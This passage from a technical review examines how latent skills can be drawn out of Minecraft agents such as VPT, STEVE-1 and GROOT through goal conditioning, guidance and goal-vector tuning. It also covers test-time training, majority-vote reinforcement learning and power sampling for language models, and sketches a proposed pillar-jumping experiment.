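Recordings can supply that term without any reward. By Bayes' rule,

π(a | o, g) = π(a | o) × P(g | o, a) / P(g | o),

so a goal makes an action more likely if players who took that action went on to reach the goal more often than players in the same situation generally did. Jumping and placing a block is rare on a plain, but it happens in nearly every recording that ends on top of a column. The formula also sets a limit. If nobody ever took an action in that situation, π(a | o) is zero and no goal can raise it.

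A title or a question narrows down the text that follows, so a tester can often draw a skill out of a language model by writing a suitable beginning. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GROOT-2*, point out that keypresses lack this structure. No particular sequence of actions has to come before a pillar, so a tester can't easily prompt VPT in the same way. A half-built column underfoot might be an exception, because a player standing on one probably means to keep building.

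### How STEVE-1 learned to take instructions

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) turned VPT into a goal-conditioned agent in four steps. This cost about $60, the price of renting a machine with eight graphics processors for 12 hours.

1. **Turn clips into vectors.** MineCLIP, the model that Fan and colleagues trained on narrated videos, converts any 16 frames of play into a list of numbers, the goal vector. Clips of similar activities get similar vectors.
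2. **Relabel old play.** A program picks a random moment in a recording, between 15 and 200 frames ahead, and assigns the vector for that moment as the goal of all the frames leading up to it. Then it picks the next moment and does the same. Whatever the player did becomes a correct demonstration of how to reach what happened next.
3. **Tune VPT.** A small added layer feeds the goal vector into the network with each frame, and behavioural cloning continues as before, now minimising −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ), where *z* is the goal vector. In a tenth of cases the training leaves the goal out, so the same network also learns to play without one.
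4. **Map text to vectors.** A second, much smaller network learns to turn a written instruction into the vector of a matching clip.

The second step used 54 million frames, about a month of continuous play. Of these, 39 million came from OpenAI's contractors, who were building houses or trying to make a diamond pickaxe. VPT agents produced the rest. Lifshitz and colleagues switched between agents at random and sometimes spun them around, so that the behaviour often changed partway through. For the fourth step, they labelled 2,000 clips by hand, less than half an hour of play, and automatically matched another 50,000 pairs of clips and labels.

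The text model seems to do little more than supply names for skills. When the researchers retrained it without any instructions containing "dirt" or "dig", the agent still dug when asked, presumably because MineCLIP already connected those words with the right pictures.

The tuned policy had one bad habit, which Baker and colleagues had also seen when they tried feeding text to a version of VPT. It often ignored the goal and did what it would have done anyway. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At each step they compute the policy's scores for every action twice, with and without the goal, and exaggerate the difference:

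score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal.

If the goal raises the chance of one of two actions from 5% to only 10%, guidance with λ = 6 raises it to 91%. Guidance can therefore make a weak tendency dominant without further training. With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did with λ = 0, and performance peaked at λ between 5 and 7.

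With a suitable text instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as the early-game VPT model, and it travelled 4.3 times as far. Each figure for STEVE-1 comes from ten episodes of two and a half minutes. The ratio for dirt is large because VPT seldom has a reason to collect it, not because VPT digs badly. The gain is much smaller for wood, which VPT collects unprompted.

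### The tower test

The closest known case of pillar jumping on request is a test in which Lifshitz and colleagues asked STEVE-1 to build a tower. They gave the instruction as a video clip, not as text:

| Task | Final goal only | Preparatory goal first |
|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | Near zero | 50% (after "get dirt") |
| Craft wooden planks | Near zero | 70% (after gathering logs) |

With the chained prompts, the agent gathered dirt until the goal switched. Then its average height rose rapidly while its supply of dirt fell. Pillar jumping should produce both changes together, whereas stacking blocks next to itself wouldn't lift the agent and walking up a hill wouldn't use dirt.

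The failure of the direct request shows how a missing situation can hide a skill. An agent with empty hands can't build anything, and the tower clip shows only the building. Late in training, STEVE-1 sometimes gathered logs and built a small tower when given only the tower clip, probably because the tower in that clip was made of logs. The success rate with chained prompts rose steadily during training.

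The 50% figure is rough. If this test used ten episodes, like the paper's other measurements, the agent built five towers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

#### Where the skill came from

Lifshitz and colleagues argue that most of STEVE-1's abilities come from VPT's pre-training, since tuning added only about 1% to the computation. To check, they ran the same tuning from four sets of weights: random weights, the pre-trained model, the early-game model, and a model that had gone through RL without the early-game stage. The network with random starting weights learned to collect dirt fairly well, but only the other three could find and chop down trees.

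This is good evidence for trees but no evidence either way for towers, because the comparison covered only simple collecting and travelling tasks. The tuning data included many hours of house-building, in which people often stand on pillars to reach the roof, so STEVE-1 could have learned pillar jumping from that data.

GROOT, a later agent, makes this a serious possibility. It was trained only on the contractor recordings, without starting from VPT's weights, yet it builds pillars with an average height of 37.6, presumably in blocks. If those runs lasted 30 seconds, like others in *GROOT*, the agent was pillar jumping almost without pause, since each jump takes a little over half a second. An agent can therefore learn the skill from the contractor recordings without the 70,000 hours of web video. STEVE-1's training included only part of those recordings, but its tower test still can't show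 that VPT already had the skill.

Surprisingly, the RL-trained weights generally gave the best agent after tuning, with noticeably better crafting and tree-chopping. So RL had not made the network unfit for other goals. But RL had rewarded wood, among other things, and a skill it had not rewarded might have fared worse. Repeating the tower test from all four starting points would help show whether pre-training supplied pillar jumping and whether RL damaged it, but nobody appears to have published this.

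### Longer videos as instructions

A 16-frame clip can show a result but not how to reach it. GROOT takes clips of 128 frames, about six seconds, and learns its own goal vectors without MineCLIP. During training, one network compresses a clip into a vector *g*, and the policy has to reproduce the clip's actions from *g* and the frames so far. The loss has two parts:

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g) + 0.01 × KL(q(g | whole clip), p(g | start of clip)).

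The first part is ordinary behavioural cloning. The second penalises the vector for carrying information that can't be predicted from the start of the clip. Without this penalty, the vector could just store the player's keypresses. With it, the agent collected about twice as much seagrass and one and a half times as much wood, two tasks where the terrain differs each time. The penalty made little difference to shooting a bow.

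When people compared agents on SkillForge, a benchmark of 30 short tasks, GROOT's rating was 150 points higher than STEVE-1's, which corresponds to winning about 70% of the time. Its advantage was largest in building and tool use. It built snow golems in 60% of attempts and made obsidian in 50%. The survival category combines the shield task with fighting spiders, hunting, planting and sleeping, so a good result there is weak evidence that an agent can use a shield.

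Diamond mining shows the benefit of the longer clips. The researchers gave each agent a diamond pickaxe and a clip of digging down, then switched to a clip of tunnelling horizontally at the depth where diamonds lie. GROOT held its depth and found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs (16%). STEVE-1 kept digging down until it got stuck on unbreakable rock, and found none. The difference is only four successes, but the agents' depth over time shows the reason for it.

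GROOT also needed much less guidance than STEVE-1, with λ at about 1.5 compared with 6.5. *GROOT* suggests that VPT's pre-training without goals left it with a broad range of habits that take strong guidance to overcome. If so, a weak response to an instruction is poor evidence that STEVE-1 lacks a skill.

#### Adding some labels

Learning goals from video alone leaves it unclear what the goal vector encodes. Cai and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The vector may encode the exact movements, so an agent shown someone walking forward to a diamond may copy the steps and walk into lava. Or it may encode nothing, so the agent's behavior doesn't depend on the video. Parkour would expose the first fault immediately, because a jump copied from one gap will fall short on a wider one.

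GROOT-2 reduces the ambiguity by labelling about 35% of the play with text taken from the game's record of events. It learns from unlabelled recordings much as GROOT did. For labelled recordings, the policy must reproduce the play from the text's vector, and an extra loss term trains the video encoder to give that same vector a high probability. A clip of someone hunting a cow should then lead to the same behaviour as a text description of it.

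Cai and colleagues tested the agents on 100 tasks in eight families, with 30 runs per task. These are the average success rates for four of the families:

| Agent | Instruction | Combat | Hunting | Riding | Planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | None | 11% | 20% | 7% | 22% |
| STEVE-1 | Text | 12% | 9% | 54% | 33% |
| STEVE-1 | Video | 15% | 10% | 38% | 43% |
| GROOT | Video | 18% | 28% | 26% | 75% |
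| GROOT-2 | Video | 37% | 48% | 51% | 77% |
| GROOT-2 | Text | 40% | 43% | 46% | 75% |

GROOT-2 doubled GROOT's success in combat. In hunting, GROOT tended to keep attacking whether or not the animal was still there, while GROOT-2 followed the animal. None of the eight task families covers building, and riding is the only one about getting around, so the table has no results for pillars or running jumps.

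Although VPT was not told the task, it succeeded at hunting twice as often as STEVE-1 did when instructed to hunt. The tuning may have weakened the skill, or STEVE-1 may have misinterpreted the goal. Lifshitz and colleagues note that when STEVE-1 is shown a clip of someone punching a cow, it may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead.

### Searching for a better goal vector

STEVE-1 is also sensitive to wording. It collected 9.2 blocks on average when prompted to "get dirt", and 26.7 with a longer prompt that repeated the request in several ways, ending with "gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". The policy's weights were the same for both prompts. A prompt affects the policy only through the vector it produces, so a researcher could search for the best vector directly.

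Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) do this with GROOT and STEVE-1 in *Preference Goal Tuning*. They freeze all of the policy's roughly 86 million weights and adjust only the goal vector, which has 512 numbers.

They start from an ordinary prompt, convert it to a vector g₀ and let the agent play. The game's reward, or a person, ranks the runs, and the researchers keep the 180 best and the 180 worst. They pair good runs with bad ones and look for the vector *g* that minimises

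The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where
Δ = [log P(good run | g) − log P(good run | g₀)] − [log P(bad run | g) − log P(bad run | g₀)].

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.6, controls how strongly each pair counts. The log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, since the game's own randomness is the same under either vector and cancels out. Δ starts at zero, when *g* equals g₀, and grows as the new vector makes good runs more likely relative to bad ones. The researchers then collected fresh runs with the new vector and repeated the process, finding improvement for up to three rounds.

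The bad runs are essential to tuning the vector. When Zhao and colleagues tuned it by imitating only the good runs, GROOT's success at mining obsidian fell from 42.0% to 18.2%. When they used both good and bad runs, it rose from 42.0% to 57.2%.

#### How large the gains are

They tested 17 tasks in two settings. One used the scenes from training, and the other changed the world, the landscape, the tools or the position of objects. The average relative gains are large, but a few tasks that began near zero pull them up. Success in one of GROOT's tasks rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, which counts as a gain of 517%. The median, calculated here from the task results, is a better guide to a typical task:

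| Agent | Scenes | Average gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | Familiar | 72.0% | 34% |
| GROOT | Changed | 73.8% | 21% |
| STEVE-1 | Familiar | 81.6% | 30% |
| STEVE-1 | Changed | 36.9% | 33% |

The comparison with careful prompting used five different starting prompts for collecting wood. Tuning from each one produced a vector that beat the best prompt people had chosen. This is convincing for wood, but one task can't show that the result holds generally.

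Full fine-tuning, which uses the same ranked runs to adjust the whole policy, did as well or better on four of the six tasks they compared in familiar scenes. On one of these it reached 62.2%, well ahead of the 44.6% from goal tuning. In changed scenes, goal tuning was ahead on all six, by 13.4% on average:

| GROOT's task | Scenes | Before | Goal tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
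| Carving pumpkins | Familiar | 48.3% | 57.8% | 58.4% |
| Carving pumpkins | Changed | 16.6% | 25.8% | 22.2% |
| Mining obsidian | Familiar | 42.0% | 57.2% | 62.2% |
| Mining obsidian | Changed | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.0% |

With 500 runs behind each tuned result, a difference such as 8.2% against 6.0% could easily be chance, but all six comparisons going the same way is harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues think that full fine-tuning memorises details of the training scenes, and that tuning only 512 numbers leaves less room for this. But LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, beat both methods on obsidian, reaching 71.2% in familiar scenes and 10.6% in changed ones.

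The 17 tasks leave out building, because the game doesn't log a reward for it. The closest thing to a test of athletic movement is a small hill-climbing experiment in which people ranked the runs. GROOT's rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0 in familiar scenes, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 on each, so the improvement may not be real. For pillar jumping, a tester could start STEVE-1 in a pit with dirt in hand and rank its runs by how high it rose on blocks it had placed. The same ranking would work from all kinds of starting prompts, including poor ones.

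### What success with frozen weights proves

Goal tuning is better evidence of elicitation than anything in the original work on STEVE-1, because it doesn't change the policy's weights. If the agent becomes better at mining obsidian, it does so with the same network it had before.

A goal vector of 512 numbers is large enough in principle to store a recording of a skill. At 32 bits each, the numbers can hold about 16,000 bits. VPT-style agents choose among roughly a million combinations of keys and mouse movement, which takes 20 bits per action, so the vector has room for some 800 actions, or 40 seconds of play. A policy that had learned to read keypresses out of its goal vector, the fault that GROOT-2 was meant to prevent, could replay the actions for a pillar without having learned to build one. The results in changed scenes make this unlikely, because a recording would fail when the trees,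 tools and terrain were different, and the tuned vectors mostly kept working.

The frozen policy in these experiments is always GROOT or STEVE-1, though, not VPT. If a tuned vector made STEVE-1 build pillars, it would be unclear, as in the tower test, where the skill came from. To test VPT, researchers could freeze its original weights, add one vector to the network's image features at the point where STEVE-1's goal enters, and train only that vector on a few recordings of pillar jumping. Since the vector would be the same in every frame, it could push VPT towards jumping and placing blocks, but the timing and the recovery from mistakes would have to come mostly from VPT. Testing in new pits would rule out a replay of the recorded actions. Repeating the experiment on the diamond agent would show whether the skill could still be drawn out after RL.

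### What failure leaves open

A failure is much harder to interpret. STEVE-1 scored zero on two of the 17 tasks both before and after tuning. Zhao and colleagues explain that their method needs the agent to succeed at least occasionally, because otherwise there are no good runs to prefer. The zeros before tuning came from 1,000 runs each, which puts the agent's success rate below about 0.3% with the prompts they used, but a different vector might still have worked.

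The skill may also be in the weights even though no goal elicits it. During tuning, STEVE-1 learns to connect goal vectors with behaviour only for events in its 54 million frames, and only for outcomes up to ten seconds away. If nobody in those recordings raised a shield, a clip of someone raising one might produce a vector the policy had never learned to act on, even if VPT's training data contained thousands of shields. MineCLIP might also give almost the same vector to blocking and to merely standing near a zombie.

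The agent may also lack something it needs, as it lacked dirt in the tower test. Before concluding anything from a failed instruction, the tester should supply the materials, try several clips and wordings, and vary the guidance. If every run still fails, goal tuning could still use a ranking of the runs by partial progress, such as climbing two blocks instead of none. If that also fails, the remaining option is to change the weights, for instance by training on the test problem itself.

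## Training and search at test time

When a model keeps failing a problem, a tester can use extra computation on it in three ways. Drawing more samples leaves the model unchanged, so a success that isn't luck shows that the model already had the skill. Searching a store of recordings lets the model copy someone who faced a similar situation, but the skill may then come from the recordings. Test-time training updates the model's weights on the problem itself, which can either draw out an existing skill or teach a new one.

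### Practising on the test problem

Test-time training follows a loop:

1. A test problem arrives.
2. A program builds a training signal from it, without the answer.
3. Training on that signal changes the weights.
4. The updated model answers.
5. The tester restores the old weights before the next problem, or keeps the new ones.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied this loop to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has two to seven worked examples in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into another, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. To train the model, the researchers hid one example's output grid and had the model predict it from the other examples. They did this for each example, then rotated, flipped, recoloured and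 reordered the grids to get up to 250 practice puzzles. They trained a separate small set of added weights for each puzzle, so practice on one didn't affect the next.

With test-time training, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.1% on the public test puzzles, up from 18.3%. Part of the gain came from having the model solve rotated and flipped copies of each puzzle and then vote on the answer. In separate tests, a smaller model solved 55% fewer puzzles when its training left out the transformed practice puzzles. Even without test-time training, the model had the same worked examples in its prompt, so training improved its use of information it already had.

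It is less clear whether the training drew out a skill or taught one. Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on many artificial puzzles of the same general kind. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's ARC competition, describes test-time training as recombining "building blocks" that are already in the weights. This would make it a form of elicitation, but the description is an interpretation, not a measurement. The gain was smaller on 27 language tasks, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. On one of them, working out whether logical expressions are true, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

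Combined with a system that writes programs, the method scored about 62% on the public ARC puzzles, close to the human average of 60.2%, and 47.5% on a hidden set. The same paper lists OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, at 82.8% on the public puzzles. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on this first version of the benchmark.

### Rewarding the most common answer

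An ARC puzzle supplies its own practice material, but a mathematics question usually comes without worked examples. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built a reward from the model's own answers instead. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers each question 64 times, and the program takes the most common answer as provisionally correct. It then gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that agrees with it and 0 to the rest, and trains on 32 of the attempts with GRPO. Zuo and colleagues repeated this over a whole benchmark up to 80 times, then tested the model on the same questions:

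| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before and after | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

These are large gains for a method that trains without correct answers. Single answers from the trained model are even more accurate than a majority vote among the original model's answers, by more than 20 points in one case. As the model improves, its majority votes become more accurate, and so does the reward.

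But some of the improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. Shao and colleagues raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21 points with random rewards. Answer length also mattered. Before training, a smaller Qwen model's answers to the easiest MATH-500 questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many must have been cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

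#### Why a vote suppresses a rare skill

Voting helps when the right answer is already the most common one. In the simplified model of reward training, the push on an answer is p(r − r̄), where *p* is its probability, *r* its reward and r̄ the average reward. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and every wrong answer is rarer, the right answer wins the vote and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is then 0.3, and the push on the right answer is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21.

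Now suppose the right answer has a probability of 5% and one wrong answer has 40%:

| Answer | Probability | Push from voting | Push from a check that knows the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Leading wrong answer | 40% | +0.24 | −0.02 |

Voting makes the wrong answer more common, which raises r̄ and penalizes every other answer more. A rare latent skill is like the 5% answer, so TTRL will tend to remove it unless an outside check rewards it.

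Drawing more votes doesn't help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate bad luck in the sample from a model that favours the wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, if the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that *m* votes miss the model's favourite is at most

e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²).

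With ρ at 40%, the majority of 65 votes is wrong at least 73% of the time, and the majority of 641 votes is wrong almost every time. The tester cannot detect this from the votes alone, because a clear majority can form for a wrong answer as well as for the right one.

Zuo and colleagues see reason for optimism in what they call a "lucky hit", where a reward is correct even though the provisional answer is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the provisional answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the provisional answer and correctly received a reward of 0. However, the share of correct rewards can be high even when training does harm. Suppose a wrong answer leads with 16.6% of the votes, the average share of the most common answer in their data, and the right answer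 has 5%. About 78% of the rewards are then correct, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

#### What happens to single problems

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked three models' performance on individual problems from two mathematics benchmarks during TTRL. The models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems throughout training. They learned to solve only 0.7% of the problems, while their accuracy fell on 21.6% that they could initially solve.

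The results varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B's overall score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though its accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems and it newly learned 0.2%. Its accuracy on the remaining problems must therefore have risen by at least 18 percentage points on average. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, accuracy fell on only 0.8% of problems.

The damage took time to appear. Among the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer at first won the vote in about 58% of training steps, but almost never did by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues therefore weaken the reward while the leading answer keeps changing, often skip training on a problem once a suspicious majority has formed, and give a small reward to popular minority answers. On AIME questions from 2025, this raised one model's score to 24.1%, compared with 15.6% for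 ordinary TTRL. But an answer needs a quarter of the votes, or 16 out of 64, to earn the minority reward, and an answer with a probability of 5% would get only about three.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) is more favourable to the method. It reports that training on self-generated rewards succeeds early and collapses later, but that small datasets prevent the collapse. It considers test-time training a safe use of these rewards, and reports that even wrong majority votes can improve reasoning. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can avoid general collapse and still lose the right answer to particular problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also summarises earlier work as showing that self-generated rewards sharpen whatever the model initially preferred.

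*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) added an exploration bonus to TTRL on MATH-500 to encourage the model to keep trying different answers. The bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but lowered pass@1. A tester looking for a latent skill might accept a lower pass@1, since one good attempt in many is enough to find the skill.

### Sharpening without training

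If TTRL mainly makes likely answers more likely, careful sampling might do the same without changing the weights. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete text to the power α and rescales the results to add up to one. The paper used α = 4, which makes a text that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely.

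Nobody can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution by rewriting. The model extends its answer by 192 tokens, picks a random point in the answer so far and writes a new continuation from there. The program accepts the new version *x*′ in place of the old one *x* with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]},

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing *x*′ when the current version is *x*. The *q* terms correct for some versions being easier to propose than others. The model makes ten such attempts before extending the answer again, which takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

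For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results came close to those of RL and sometimes passed them:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling scored 25 points higher than ordinary sampling on MATH500, but low-temperature sampling, which favours the most likely next token at each step, accounts for about 19 of those points. The rewriting therefore adds only about 6. The largest reported win over RL, by 60 points on HumanEval, is also misleading, because RL had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. The results are still strong evidence of elicitation. The weights never changed and nobody supplied an answer, so nearly all of what RL gained on MATH500 must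 have been available in the base model.

Power sampling can favor a rare answer that would lose a majority vote, because it sharpens the distribution over complete texts, and a common answer may be spread over many of them. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through a single text with a probability of 5% and spreads the remaining 95% over wrong texts with 1% each. If 40 of the wrong texts give the same answer, that answer beats the right one in a vote. But with α = 4, the right text has a weight of 0.05⁴, or 0.00000625, and the 95 wrong texts together have 95 × 0.01⁴, or 0.00000095, so the right answer's probability rises to 87%. If a single wrong text had the 40% instead, the right answer's probability would fall to almost zero.

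Sharpening might help VPT build pillars in the same way, because the next keypresses are fairly predictable once it has started one, whereas it can wander off in countless ways. But standing still or holding "forward" is even more predictable, and sharpening might favour these actions instead. The method would also be harder to run in Minecraft. Rewriting an answer from the middle requires only the text, but replaying an episode from the middle requires restoring the game and VPT's memory to that moment.

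### Training on one problem with an outside check

An external check can reward a rare success that a majority vote would suppress. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes with each round of test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), and uses an external tool to verify answers so that a better one can overtake it.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time, with a program scoring every attempt. They chose problems for which nobody knows the best solution, such as making a piece of graphics-processor code run faster. The 120-billion-parameter model made 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, 25,600 in all, and they updated a small set of added weights after each round. A run cost about $500.

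They wanted one excellent solution, so they changed the training objective. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward, whereas their method maximises log E[e^(βR)], where *R* is the reward and E is an average over attempts. Each attempt then counts in proportion to e^(βR). With β = 50, for example, an attempt that scores 1.0 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores 0.9. They also started many attempts from good solutions the model had already found, so that it could improve them instead of starting over.

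The best code it produced ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of processor, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On another type, the time fell from 1,371 to 1,161. On one mathematical problem, it improved on the previous record only in the fifth decimal place. Yuksekgonul and colleagues worked only on problems with continuous rewards, in which a slightly better attempt earns a slightly higher score.

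### Copying recorded players with VPT

Instead of training an agent that acts, the tester can also have it search recorded human demonstrations. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, did this for BASALT 2022, a Minecraft competition with no reward function. Agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a village house, and human judges compared videos of their attempts.

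Malato and colleagues used VPT only to interpret the game, not to choose actions. They fed the pre-trained network recordings of people doing the task, and it turned each moment into a list of 1,024 numbers. During play, the network did the same for the agent's current view, and a program found the recorded moment with the most similar list. The agent then copied the recorded player's keypresses. The program searched again when the agent's situation drifted too far from the recording, or after 128 actions.

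The agent came second overall, behind one that combined object detection with hand-written rules, but both fell far short of human players. It did best at finding caves, where it beat the winner. In a separate cave-finding test, it succeeded in 43% of episodes, compared with 24% to 33% for three sizes of VPT fine-tuned on the same 100 recordings. Preparing the recordings took 32 minutes, while fine-tuning took 108 to 212 minutes.

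Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier version in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*. It found caves in 40% of episodes and was the only method they tested that won any fights against zombies or spiders. The fine-tuned VPT models won none, although they had trained on the same recordings of people fighting.

This shows that VPT's network can recognise similar situations, which is part of what a skill requires, but not that VPT can carry out the skill, because the agent copied every keypress from recordings of a person. With recordings of pillar jumping in the store, the agent could probably climb out of a pit even if VPT itself had lost the ability. Copying works better for pillar jumping, where the rhythm of jumping and placing blocks is the same each time, than for parkour, where gaps differ in width.

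### What it would take to train VPT in a pit

Zuo and colleagues leave long-task agents for future work. Test-time RL on pillar jumping would need a way to repeat the problem, a signal of success and enough attempts. The numbers below are a plan for such an experiment, not results.

VPT would start each attempt in the same pit, with dirt in hand and the same few seconds of play in its memory. This is possible because a program can restore a saved Minecraft world. A robot stuck in a real hole can't start again so easily, so it would need to practise in a simulation of the hole.

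The success signal should come from a program that rewards the greatest height at which the agent stands on a block it has placed. This gives partial credit for the first block, much like the continuous rewards in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments. Majority voting would do harm here. If 95 attempts in 100 end at the bottom of the pit, rewarding the most common outcome would make the agent stay there even more often.

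**Enough attempts.** If the reward came only for leaving the pit, the number needed would depend heavily on how often VPT succeeds at the start:

| Initial success rate | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Expected successes in 25,600 attempts, without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 1,280 |
| 1% | 47% | 256 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26 |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.3 |

At 30 seconds each, 25,600 attempts would take about 213 hours of play. That should be enough if VPT escapes once in 1,000 attempts. If it escapes once in 100,000, the run would probably end without a success. The tester would then have to rely on partial credit, or start some attempts on a column that VPT half built in an earlier attempt.

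That much practice could teach the skill from nothing, so the tester would have to compare the number of attempts VPT needed with the number needed by a model pre-trained on videos without pillar jumping, and then try both models in new pits. Training the diamond agent in the same pit would show how much harder the skill had become to elicit after RL.

The tester could restore the diamond agent's original weights after this practice, so the agent need not lose any of its mining skills. If the tester kept the new weights from pit to pit, the agent might get better at climbing but could begin to forget how to mine diamonds.

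The other two skills would be harder to train this way. To learn to use a shield, the agent would have to survive long enough to practise. In parkour, a program could give credit for each platform reached, but a jump that almost clears the first gap would earn the same credit as one that falls well short. Unless VPT sometimes clears that gap already, the tester would have to start with narrower gaps and widen them as the agent improved.
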